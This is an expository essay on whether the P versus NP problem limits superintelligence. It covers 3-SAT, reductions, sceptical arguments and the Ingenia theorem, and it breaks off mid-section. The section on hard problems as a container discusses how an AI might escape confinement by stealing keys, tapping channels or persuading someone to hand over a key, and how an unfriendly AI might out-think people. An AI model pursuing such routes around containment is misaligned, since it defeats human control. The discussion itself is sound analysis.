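# Does P versus NP Bear on Whether Superintelligence Is Possible?

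## What P versus NP asks, and what superintelligence means

P versus NP is an open problem in theoretical computer science. It asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, in current discussion usually an artificial one, that far surpasses human beings at nearly every mental task. The two subjects are connected because much intellectual work, such as looking for a proof or an engineering design, resembles search, and recognising a good answer often seems much easier than finding one. If finding answers is inherently harder than checking them, that might limit what any machine can do, whereas an algorithm that made finding them as easy as checking them might give a machine abilities that no human has. Whether either inference holds depends on the exact meanings of the two terms, which are narrower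 than a casual reader might expect.

### Checking an answer and finding one

A small logical puzzle shows the difference. The computer scientist Stephen Cook (2022), in *The P Versus NP Problem*, the official description of the question for the Clay Mathematics Institute, gives a formula with four variables, each of which is either true or false. With the variables renamed A, B, C and D, the formula sets four conditions:

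- A, or B, or C
- not A, or B, or not C
- A, or not B, or D
- not A, or not C, or not D

The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables meets all four conditions at once. Setting A and B to true and C and D to false works. This takes a few seconds to check, because A satisfies the first and third conditions, B satisfies the second, and "not C" satisfies the fourth. The obvious way to find a solution is to go through all 16 settings. Nine of them work, so the search is short here. But every additional variable doubles the number of settings, and a formula with many conditions may have only one solution or none.

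Computer scientists call the general form of this puzzle 3-SAT. Each condition joins three literals (variables or their negations) with "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies every condition. SAT is the same question for any logical formula.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm decides in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have short certificates that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the certificate is a setting of the variables that makes the formula true. The definition doesn't require a certificate when the answer is no, and nobody knows a short, general way to prove that a formula has no solution. Every problem in P also belongs to NP, because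 a checker that can solve the problem itself needs no certificate. The open question is whether every problem in NP also belongs to P. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", and Aaronson (2011) warns in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that it does not mean "non-polynomial".

Comparing how the number of steps grows with the input for two methods shows why the line is drawn at polynomial time. One method takes n³ steps, and the other tries all 2ⁿ settings of n variables. The times assume a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

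| n | n³ steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8,000 | 8 millionths of a second | about 1 million | a thousandth of a second |
| 50 | 125,000 | about a ten-thousandth of a second | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | a thousandth of a second | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware does little for brute force. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as fast could handle inputs ten times as long by the cubic method, but only about ten more variables by brute force. Better algorithms help more. Cook cites an algorithm for 3-SAT that takes roughly 1.5ⁿ steps, which would cut the last entry in the table from 40 trillion years to about thirteen, and later algorithms are faster still. But 1.5ⁿ is still exponential, and at 200 variables the algorithm Cook cites would need billions of billions of years. Nobody has shown that any of the later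 algorithms runs in polynomial time.

### Reductions and the hardest problems in NP

A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. For example, the formula above can be translated into a case of the clique problem, which is to decide whether a network of points and links contains k points that all link to one another. The network has one point for each literal in each condition, twelve in all. Two points are linked if they come from different conditions and do not contradict each other, as A and "not A" would. The formula can be satisfied exactly when this network contains a clique of four.

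The solution already given yields a clique of four: A from the first condition, B from the second, A again from the third and "not C" from the fourth. None of these contradicts another, so all four points are linked. Conversely, any four points that are all linked to one another must come from four different conditions, and making those literals true meets every condition. The network therefore has a clique of four exactly when the formula has a solution. Drawing the network requires checking 66 pairs of points, and for longer formulas the work grows only polynomially. A fast algorithm for cliques would therefore give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, and in that sense the clique problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

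A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Cook showed that SAT is NP-complete. The existence of such a problem is not obvious, because it has to capture timetables, routes, codes and proofs alike. Every problem in NP has a checking program, and a logical formula can describe that program's run step by step, with the input filled in and the certificate left as variables. The formula has a solution exactly when some certificate would pass the check. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP.

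Such an algorithm could be used to find solutions as well as to determine whether they exist. Given a fast yes-or-no test for SAT, one can set A to true and check whether the formula still has a solution. If it doesn't, one sets A to false. Then one does the same for B. Four rounds give a full solution to the small formula. This matters for arguments about intelligence because a machine that produces a proof or a design is much more useful than one that can only report that it exists.

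### Who posed the question

In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel came close to the question when he asked how far a machine could improve on exhaustive search in looking for a proof of a given length. Johnson (2012), in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*, traces what followed. Cook published the first NP-completeness results in 1971. Leonid Levin, then a student in Moscow, independently reached much the same results and published them in 1973 in a two-page paper with six "universal search problems". Richard Karp's 1972 paper showed how widespread NP-completeness was. It presented 21 NP-complete problems, including satisfiability, many of them familiar from scheduling, packing and network design. Karp (2010), *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, reprints the paper with a new introduction, in which he recalls that most of the reductions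 "were easy to find". Thousands of NP-complete problems are now known.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof either way. The question was still open in late 2026. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* notes that the institute still listed it as unsolved, and that the faster 3-SAT algorithms OpenAI and Anthropic announced that October do not resolve it.

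### What the question leaves out

Under these definitions, an algorithm's running time is the time it takes on the hardest input of each length, so an algorithm that is quick on all but a handful of formulas still counts as slow. A proof that P differs from NP would show that every algorithm for 3-SAT is slow on some inputs, but not that those inputs turn up in practice. Cook allows that even then, every problem in NP might have an algorithm that is fast on "most" inputs.

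NP-completeness also concerns exact answers. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places, and its yes-or-no version is whether a trip within a given length exists. A route one percent over that length doesn't show that one exists, though it may still be useful to a driver. Karp says rule-of-thumb methods often find near-optimal solutions to NP-hard problems, but their success "remains a mystery".

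The theory measures how the number of steps grows as inputs get longer. It ignores constant factors and counts any fixed power of the input length as polynomial. An algorithm that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial, yet it would take 10¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of length ten. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that cubic-time tests exist for a large range of network properties, but the constants are so enormous that nobody could run the tests. Aaronson gives the opposite example of an exponential algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps. On an input of length one million, it takes about one step, whereas an n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ algorithm takes 10⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰. Theorists keep the convention because such cases are rare among problems that people meet in practice, and because changing the type of computer seldom changes whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time. The convention is a good rule of thumb, but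 an argument about real machines cannot assume that it always holds.

For the same reason, the theory does not measure the difficulty of any single instance. A program that simply prints the right answer to one particular puzzle is always fast, and complexity theory does not cover how somebody found that program. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, but one instance of it, a 24,978-stop tour of Sweden, has been completely solved, as Eurasia Review recounts. Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528, which left less than a hundredth of one percent to gain. In May 2004, fourteen months after Helsgaun found his route, they proved that it was the shortest possible, using computation equivalent to about 85 years on one processor.

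### What superintelligence means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and general wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Under either definition, the intellect could be a computer, a network of computers or living tissue. The 1998 paper excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person can.

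Both versions measure a machine against human performance. Neither requires the best possible answer to any problem or sets a condition on how the effort grows with the size of the task. Suppose the best human planners produce delivery routes five percent longer than the shortest possible, and a machine produces routes one percent longer than the shortest. The machine outperforms the planners, but it has not solved the routing problem in the complexity-theory sense. To count as superintelligent, it would need a comparable or larger lead in nearly all fields, but it would not have to find the optimum for every input in any of them.

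Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, distinguishes optimal performance, which nothing could improve on, from "strongly superhuman" performance, which beats all humans by a significant margin. A superintelligence must reach one or the other in every domain. At tic-tac-toe, it can only match a careful human, who already plays perfectly. Yudkowsky also expects that no human could point to a plan that would serve the machine's goals better than the machine's own plan. This is a strong requirement, but it is still a comparison with humans. Physical law would limit such a machine, though the entry adds that "bounded" does not mean "small".

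These definitions set a minimum level of ability but no maximum. "Greatly exceeds" covers both a machine that does a century of good research in a year and one that finds every proof of reasonable length and the best design for any purpose. The closer a writer's idea of superintelligence is to the second machine, the more the answer to P versus NP could matter.

### The possible outcomes

If P differs from NP, no algorithm on an ordinary computer can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, however intelligent its designer. This alone does not determine whether it is easy to find approximate answers or to solve typical or particular instances.

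A proof that P equals NP might not provide a usable algorithm. The algorithm's running time could be n¹⁰⁰ or include a constant factor too large for any computer to handle, or the proof could be non-constructive, showing that a polynomial-time algorithm exists without supplying one. The mathematical question would be settled, but software, industry and cryptography could go on much as before.

A proof that P equals NP could have large practical effects if it came with a practical algorithm. Cook calculates that a method that solves 3-SAT in n² steps could factor 200-digit numbers in minutes, and so break codes that protect financial transactions on the Internet. It would also let a computer find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length. He says the same could be done for aircraft wing designs, physical theories and music, if somebody first supplies an efficient test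 for recognising a good result.

P versus NP may also stay undecided, either because nobody finds a proof or because the accepted axioms of mathematics do not settle it. In 1955 the mathematician John Nash conjectured that breaking complex ciphers takes exponential time, but he did not expect anyone to prove the conjecture, even if it were true. If P versus NP stayed undecided, people would go on acting on their expectations and the algorithms they have.

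Writers who connect P versus NP with superintelligence take three positions. Some hold that superintelligence requires P to equal NP, or that the hardness of important problems will otherwise keep every machine close to the human level. Others hold that the answer hardly matters, because a machine could surpass humans without solving every instance of a hard problem quickly and exactly. Still others hold that a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would itself bring about superintelligence.

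## The claim that superintelligence would require P to equal NP

Sceptics who appeal to complexity theory make three claims of very different strength. The strong claim is that a superintelligence would have to solve NP-hard problems efficiently, and so can exist only if P equals NP. The moderate claim is that machines may overtake people, but their lead will stay small because both face the same hard problems. The policy claim, which concerns safety, is that hard problems will contain any AI, perhaps even if nobody deliberately uses them as a barrier. These claims need separate tests, because evidence for the moderate claim gives little support to the strong one.

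### What the strong form takes for granted

Written out in full, the strong form has two premises:

1. A superintelligence must solve every instance of every NP-complete problem exactly and in polynomial time.
2. If P differs from NP, no algorithm on an ordinary computer can do that.

If both premises are true, a superintelligence that runs on an ordinary computer requires P to equal NP. The second premise follows from the definitions. The first is easy to overlook because the bare claim that superintelligence needs P to equal NP leaves it out. "NP-complete" is also a more cautious term here than "NP-hard", which would include problems that no computer could solve even if P equalled NP, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

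The usual definitions of superintelligence do not support the first premise. Bostrom defines it by comparison with people, who don't solve NP-complete problems efficiently. Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes Aaronson making the same point about robots that take over the world. Such robots would only need better heuristics than the imperfect ones people inherited from evolution, not the ability to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time.

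A defender could try to repair the premise by defining superintelligence more strictly, as a machine that finds the best possible answer to every problem, however large. Such a machine would require P to equal NP. But the argument would then rule out only that machine, and not one that does a century of good research in a year.

Another way to repair the argument is to suppose that human methods are already about as good as any polynomial-time method could be, so that a machine could do much better only if P equalled NP. No theorem supports this claim about the human brain, and games are evidence against it. Chess and Go, generalised to boards of any size, are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, and programs now beat the best human players at both.

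Even if a machine did have to solve every NP-complete problem that people encounter in practice, it might not need P to equal NP. It would need a practical algorithm, and an exponential algorithm can be practical for inputs of realistic size, while a polynomial one can be too slow to use.

It is hard to find a named author who defends the first premise, though the computer scientist Toby Walsh comes close in tone. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) expects that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some kinds of problem or find good approximate answers to them. But he also predicts that AI will reach superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years. The strong form seems to appear mostly in critics' rebuttals.

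### An impossibility argument that does not use P versus NP

In 2012, the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann argued that superintelligence is out of reach, but his argument was based on computability. Computability theory is about whether an algorithm can solve a problem at all, given unlimited time. An algorithm can solve any problem in NP by trying every possible certificate, whereas Wiedermann's argument is about problems that no algorithm can solve.

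The arithmetical hierarchy sorts such problems by how many alternating "there is" and "for every" conditions it takes to state them. Saying that a program stops takes only one "there is", since it means that there is a step at which the program stops. Whether a program stops on only finitely many inputs is a harder problem. It does if there is some length such that, for every longer input and every number of steps, the program is still running after that many steps. This "there is" followed by "for every" puts the problem in the class Σ₂.

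Wiedermann models minds as interactive systems that change over time in ways no single program fixes in advance, which makes them formally more powerful than a standard computer. These systems form an infinite hierarchy, and he calls any level above the human one superintelligent. He argues that Σ₂ is an upper bound on human-level intelligence. Since Σ₂ contains problems whose complexity grows faster than any computable function, he concludes that not even exponential growth in computing power could make a machine superintelligent.

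A proof that P equals NP would not affect this argument, because it would only speed up work on problems that computers can already solve. But like the strong form, the argument sets the requirement for superintelligence too high. Wiedermann's levels differ in what a system can solve in principle. Under Bostrom's definition, a machine could stay at the human level of this hierarchy and still be superintelligent by doing the same kinds of work far better than any person.

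### The same wall for people and machines

The moderate form of the claim is that no mind is vastly more capable than another, because "all minds face the same fundamental computing bottlenecks", as a commenter on the forum thread *What To Do* puts it. The commenter recalls this as a recurring theme in the novelist Greg Egan's fiction. More people hold this form, and it does not depend on an inflated definition of superintelligence.

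Walsh gives the academic version of the claim in arguing against the technological singularity, which he defines as the point at which a machine begins to redesign itself and its intelligence grows exponentially. He argues that "even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity". For example, if computers double in speed every two years and the only method for a problem takes 2ⁿ steps for n variables, each doubling adds one variable to the largest problem they can solve in a day. If the number of steps grows faster than exponentially, each doubling helps even less. Walsh concedes that much of the theory is about worst cases and that AI often relies on heuristics, but he holds that heuristics have fundamental limits too. He concludes that runaway growth is improbable, which is compatible with a machine that passes human ability and keeps improving at an ordinary pace.

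*Many common problems are NP-hard and why that matters for AI*, an essay cross-posted to the forum LessWrong in 2025, applies the idea to daily life. Packing a suitcase within a weight limit is the knapsack problem, planning errands is the travelling salesman problem, and seating wedding guests is a problem of dividing up a network. "Even superhuman intelligences will struggle with them," the author writes, assuming that such intelligences can exist. Current language models give better answers when they spend longer on a problem, but the graphs that show this have a logarithmic axis. Each equal step of improvement therefore multiplies the computing time needed, and the author notes that a user can double the bill only a limited number of times.

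The everyday examples are weaker than they look, mainly because they are small. The essay gives more than three million routes through ten errands and trillions through fifteen. A computer that checked a billion routes a second could try every route in under a hundredth of a second for ten errands and in about 22 minutes for fifteen. In the comments, the author mostly agrees with Branwen's criticism of such arguments and calls complexity "a soft limit in some circumstances".

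Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, used the idea to reassure people about their jobs. In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*, he asks why digital computers did not make mathematicians obsolete. NASA once employed people to calculate by hand. Machines have since become a billion times more capable, but the agency's programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists now far outnumber the human computers it had in the 1960s. Each gain in computing power let computers take on new problems, and people had to work out how to program the machines to solve them. He writes that theorists have proved some problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who push back that boundary need not fear for lack of work, "at least for now".

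The history is good evidence about the computers of the last century, but the appeal to theory is much weaker. Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems will always be hard, and the problems that theorists have proved hard are just as hard for people. Human work would remain only if people were better than machines at finding ways around the difficulty, and complexity theory gives no reason to expect that. Myhrvold's examples of impressive AI are programs for chess and Go, and Branwen points out that these games are hard in the same sense as the mathematics that is supposed to stay out of machines' reach.

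Myhrvold thinks that machines will reach the human level. GeekWire reports that he told a Seattle audience in March 2025 that AI was three to five "miracles" away from human intelligence and that "I think we'll get there". He said AI still lacked the ability to create a new abstract concept and reason about it, and he did not mention computational hardness.

### The moderate form in eight steps

These writers leave many premises unstated. Branwen reconstructed the argument step by step, mainly from Ramez Naam's version, which applied it to AIs that design their successors. The table summarizes each step and labels what kind of statement it is.

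| Step | Statement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most tasks that an intelligent agent must solve are in hard complexity classes | Theorems about general problems, plus a claim about the world |
| 2 | Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes | Conjecture, plus a claim about the world |
| 3 | So the best agent solves only slightly larger problems than the rest | Arithmetic if all agents use the same exponential method, otherwise a claim about the world |
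| 4 | Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward | Claim about the world |
| 5 | Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences | Claim about the world |
| 6 | So an AI that becomes the best agent has only small long-term consequences | Inference from steps 1 to 5 |
| 7 | If each AI has small consequences, all AIs together have small consequences | Claim about the world |
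| 8 | So AI will have only small long-term consequences | Conclusion from steps 6 and 7 |

Complexity theory contributes most to the first step. Branwen's list of hard tasks includes the travelling salesman problem, 3-SAT, theorem proving, Go, the training of deep neural networks and planning with incomplete information. Theorists have proved hardness results for general versions of all of these, but they have not proved that an agent has to solve the general version, or that most of what an agent does is on such a list. Branwen also gives NP as an example of a hard class, but NP includes all the easy problems in P, so the argument applies only to tasks that are NP-hard.

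The second step depends on the conjecture that P differs from NP, but it is a much stronger claim. Even if the conjecture is true, it does not establish the size at which problems become hard to solve or show that the time needed grows exponentially. The solved tour of Sweden had nearly 25,000 stops, a size few people would call small.

The arithmetic behind the third step is sound when two agents use the same method. If that method takes 2ⁿ steps for n variables, an agent that runs it a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time. But agents can also use different methods. On equally fast machines, a method that takes 1.5ⁿ steps can handle 85 variables in the time a 2ⁿ method needs for 50, even though both take exponential time.

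The argument stops being mathematical at the fourth step. No theorem relates the size of a solved problem to money, influence or scientific discoveries, or describes how such gains accumulate over time and across many machines. Branwen calls each of the first five steps questionable or false.

Branwen nevertheless accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises. But it follows only if "most tasks" in the first step means all the tasks that matter. Suppose that, in the complexity-theory sense, nine-tenths of an agent's tasks are hard and the rest, such as reading, recalling and calculating, are easy. A machine could be a million times faster than a person at the easy tenth, and none of the eight steps establishes a limit on what it could achieve with that speed.

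The conclusion is also about consequences, so it doesn't make superintelligence impossible. But whether an agent "greatly exceeds" others, as Bostrom's definition requires, may depend on what is measured. An agent that solves slightly larger problems than anyone else has a small lead in problem size, but its lead may be large in how often it beats a rival or how much money it saves a shipping company.

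### Hard problems as a container

If the same limit applies to people and machines, it might also protect people from machines. Phil Goetz made an early version of this argument in August 2005 on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence. Särelä (2005) quotes it in *Re: Complexity tells us to maybe not fear UFAI*, where UFAI means unfriendly AI, one whose goals conflict with human welfare. Goetz reasoned that more intelligent thinking means adding knowledge or layers of abstraction, and that the computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of things the thinker reasons about. He concluded that people could give an AI a tenth or a hundredth of a human's computing power and "guarantee that it won't outthink us", or at least that it would do so very slowly.

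Exponential growth is a weak basis for that guarantee. If each extra item doubles the work, a machine with a hundredth of a person's computing power can handle about seven fewer items, perhaps 43 where the person manages 50. Exponential growth limits the disadvantage of having less power just as it limits the advantage of having more, and a better method would remove the disadvantage. With a 1.5ⁿ method, the machine could handle 74 items on a hundredth of the power. Chris Paget raised this possibility in the thread, replying that the AI might optimise itself to work well within any limit.

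Mikko Särelä objected that Paget, in turn, was assuming that the AI's problems have tractable solutions, which made P versus NP "highly relevant". Many interesting problems are NP-hard, he wrote, and an AI "will not have a philosopher's stone" for calculating faster than calculation allows. But if P equals NP and the AI is the first to discover it, it could do things much faster than anyone expected. Good approximation algorithms would have a similar effect, because the AI could then do well with little computing power. On his account, P equalling NP would make an AI more dangerous, but an AI could exist without it. He also suspected that each generation of hardware is harder to design than the last, which would slow a machine that upgrades itself. Still, he did not think confining an AI was a good strategy.

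Keith Adams, who was involved in starting Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013, gives the fullest recent statement of the policy form. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence depends on a word with no technical definition. He writes that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence or compute bounds on it, and that abbreviations such as "ASI", for artificial superintelligence, only make a vague idea sound precise. Hardness, he says, does have a technical definition. It is a property of the problem, so a result about it covers every possible solver, and it holds for any machine that works on the principles of known computers.

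Adams argues that people who want to contain AI should build obstacles out of hard problems, as cryptographers do when they design ciphers that an attacker without the key can break only by solving one. Even if nobody does this, he thinks hard problems are so common in ordinary life that they will probably constrain AIs anyway, as they constrain people. He therefore opposes extreme measures such as nationalising the industry or banning branches of computing research, and thinks anyone who proposes them should first produce a theory at least as rigorous as computational complexity. He admits that P ≠ NP is unproved, though he says all serious students of the question believe it. He does not claim that cryptography converts directly into a method for AI safety.

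The argument works well against stories about dangerous AI in which the machine starts with unlimited powers of calculation and the only question is how it would act in the physical world. Adams answers that "there are no gods, even in the pure land of bits". Complexity theory gives good reason to doubt any plot that depends on a machine breaking any cipher or finding the perfect plan for anything.

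The comparison with cryptography is weaker, because Adams explains hardness through NP-complete problems and ciphers need a different kind of hardness. As *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* points out, NP-hardness concerns the worst cases and doesn't indicate how common they are. A cipher has to resist attack nearly every time it is used. Public-key cryptography therefore relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert on typical inputs. Nobody has shown that P ≠ NP implies that such functions exist. Factoring large numbers, the basis of one widely used system, is not known to be NP-hard.

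Even a sound cipher keeps an attacker out only if every way around it is hard as well. Branwen lists ways the US National Security Agency got at data without a mathematical breakthrough, according to the documents leaked by Edward Snowden. It intercepted computers in the mail to plant hardware bugs, stole keys and tapped cables. An AI that wanted to get past an encrypted barrier could look for similar routes, or persuade somebody to hand over the key.

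There is a simpler objection to Adams's second conclusion, that AIs will be boxed in without anyone's effort. He mentions hydrogen bombs and weaponised pathogens as the terrors of an earlier generation. The people who built the bombs faced the same intractable problems that he expects to hold back an AI, but they needed only a design that worked, not the best possible one. To show that hardness will contain an AI, Adams would have to show that the particular tasks it could use to do harm are hard, in the cases it would meet and at the quality it would need. His essay does not show this, although he asks for that kind of rigour from the people he criticises.

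## The claim that learning systems cannot escape intractability

Walsh and Adams treat hard problems as obstacles that an AI would face once it existed. Other sceptics apply complexity theory to building and running the AI itself. Most of a modern AI system's behaviour comes from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the numerical settings of a neural network until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. If finding good settings is intractable, human-level AI could be possible in principle but impossible for engineers to build in practice.

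### The tractable cognition thesis

This line of argument began in cognitive science. A theory of the mind often describes an ability as a function, such as one that takes a set of observations and returns their most probable explanation. Brains are finite and often have only seconds to respond, so the theory is implausible if the function would take centuries to compute. The philosopher Marcello Frixione made a similar argument in 2001. *Tractable Cognition*, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij's 2003 doctoral thesis, presents the idea as the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that only tractably computable functions describe cognitive systems.

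Many researchers take "tractable" to mean computable in polynomial time. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, van Rooij (2008) uses tractability to narrow the range of possible theories of cognition, but warns that the polynomial version may exclude some that are true. She proposes fixed-parameter tractability instead, which allows the running time to grow exponentially, but only in some quantity that stays small. Suppose a host with n guests wants to leave out at most k of them so that no two of the rest are quarrelling. The general problem is NP-complete. But one guest from each quarrelling pair must go, so the host can pick any such pair, try removing each of the two, and repeat with another pair. The search stops after k removals, so it has at most 2ᵏ branches. For k = 10 that is about a thousand, whether there are 50 guests or 5,000.

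The chapter *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews evidence from categorisation, language and social reasoning. In several cases the fixed-parameter version of the thesis holds where the polynomial version fails. In one case of social reasoning, what people find difficult does not match what is computationally difficult.

Taken alone, the thesis favours human-level AI. If everything people do is tractable, a machine could do it too without a fast method for NP-hard problems in general. But somebody or something still has to find the right algorithm. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) examines three proposals for making cognition tractable. One of them, the adaptive toolbox, treats the mind as a collection of simple rules, each suited to a particular kind of situation. The paper argues that all three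 proposals only move the intractability to evolution, which had to find a mind of that kind. The best-known complexity argument against human-level AI applies the same reasoning to engineers, who would also have to find such a mind.

### The Ingenia theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. The paper assumes ideal conditions for her. It assumes that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable algorithm exists and may even be fast. It also assumes that her data contain no errors and that she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

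Their formal version of her task has the name AI-by-Learning. Dr. Ingenia receives a limit K on the length of her program and a way of sampling from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. Situations and behaviours are strings of zeros and ones, and n is the length of the situation strings. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the smaller set of human-like behaviours for situation s. She has to find a program of length at most K whose output A(s) satisfies

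Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the required improvement over it. Dr. Ingenia's search only needs to succeed with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, but they must be "non-negligible", meaning at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large enough. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, ten of them human-like, with n = 100 and d = 2. Guessing is right 1 percent of the time, so the program would have to be right 1.01 percent of the time, and the search would have to find such a program only once in 10,000 attempts.

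To show that even this is hard, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It provides samples that pair an n-bit string with a single bit, a size limit k, and a promise that one of two things is true:

- some efficient program of size at most k predicts the bit perfectly
- no program of size at most k predicts it with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is now a constant between 0 and 1

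The task is to determine which case holds. In 2022 the theorist Shuichi Hirahara proved a hardness result for learning programs, and it follows that this task is intractable, even though the two cases look easy to tell apart. For δ = 1/2 and n = 10,000, the second case allows an advantage over coin-tossing of less than one part in 10³⁰.

The rest of the proof reduces Perfect-vs-Chance to AI-by-Learning. If a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed, one could run it on samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, with the strings as situations, the bits as behaviours, and K equal to k. One could then test the resulting program on fresh samples, repeat this many times, and keep the best program. If a perfect program exists, the learner will, with high probability, find one that clearly beats guessing. If none exists, no program it could return will do so. This procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance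 quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues call the conclusion, that AI-by-Learning is intractable, the Ingenia Theorem.

They describe human-like AI as possible in principle but "provably infeasible". That is too strong, because they prove that the problem is NP-hard, which makes it infeasible only if P differs from NP. Since their reduction uses random sampling, the result also depends on randomised algorithms being unable to solve NP-complete problems quickly. Most theorists believe both conditions hold, but neither has been proved. If P equalled NP, a computer could quickly find a short, fast program that fits a given set of examples, and this barrier would disappear. So if the theorem applied to real human behaviour, it would show that human-like AI by machine learning in effect requires P to equal NP, which is close to the strong form of the sceptics' claim.

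Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which look human-like in casual tests but which rigorous tests will show to be wrong in exponentially many situations. In their view, anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough. They also reject building a mind piece by piece, from separate models of language, perception and reasoning. If engineers could make the pieces and join them tractably, they would have a tractable way to model the whole, which the theorem rules out.

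### Any distribution, or the human one

The weak point is the distribution D. In a reply to the paper, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that D has two meanings. In the informal account it is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast algorithm can sample from.

The reduction requires that D can be anything, because it gives the learner data from an arbitrary Perfect-vs-Chance problem. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on such data and still do its own job well. With D unrestricted, the theorem is sound, but it shows only that some easily computed functions are hard to learn. Guerzhoy notes that this has been well known since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning. If D is human behaviour, the name AI-by-Learning fits, but the paper doesn't show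 that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to that problem.

To show the gap in the proof, Guerzhoy replaces "human-like AI" with "image recognition in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. With the mathematics unchanged, the proof would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable. Yet in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network that classified them well. Because a defender of the proof could say they succeeded by luck, Guerzhoy adds a trivial example, learning to tell whether the average brightness of an image is above or below the midpoint of the scale. The same proof would show that this is intractable too.

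Human behaviour is highly structured. Records of people playing chess contain almost only legal moves, and the scenes people respond to have the regularities of natural images. A learning method can exploit such structure through its inductive bias, which is its built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, which succeeded on ImageNet, apply the same small filters across the whole picture. This suits photographs because an edge or an eye can appear anywhere in them. No method is best on all conceivable data, but a good one may exist for a particular kind of data.

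This also casts doubt on the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data and a low pass mark make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than the real one, but requiring her method to handle any distribution may make it much harder. Nobody has shown which effect is larger. An early report in Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch language and literature, on a talk by van Rooij described the hardness as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose an architecture.

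Guerzhoy considers a possible repair. People can carry out algorithms, including some whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know the rule, so the record of human behaviour might contain unlearnable parts. He doubts that this is enough, because people usually need pen and paper for long calculations, and learning may become easy if the data include the intermediate steps. Removing those steps, or hiding the key of a cipher, may make learning impossible, but only because information is missing from the data. The algorithms people execute may also be known ones, in which case the training data could include their code.

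He claims only that the paper leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable. Van Rooij and Guest have kept their conclusion. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they rely on the 2024 result to warn psychologists against replacing the people they study with "decoys".

### Why hard-to-train networks get trained

Theorists had proved a hardness result about neural networks decades earlier, and its history shows how little such a result may imply for practice. In 1987 Stephen Judd proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given network has a setting of connection weights that produces the right output for every example in a training set. The problem remains NP-complete even if the network only has to get two-thirds of the examples right. Judd's hard cases used large, irregular networks, so his proof left open whether the problem might be easy for simple ones.

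*Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (Blum and Rivest, 1988) ended that hope. The network has n inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden nodes that receive all the inputs, and an output node that receives their results. Each node computes a weighted sum and outputs +1 or −1 depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. The possible inputs are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and each hidden node defines a plane that divides the corners into two groups. Training the network means placing the two planes so that the output node can separate the positive examples from the negative ones.

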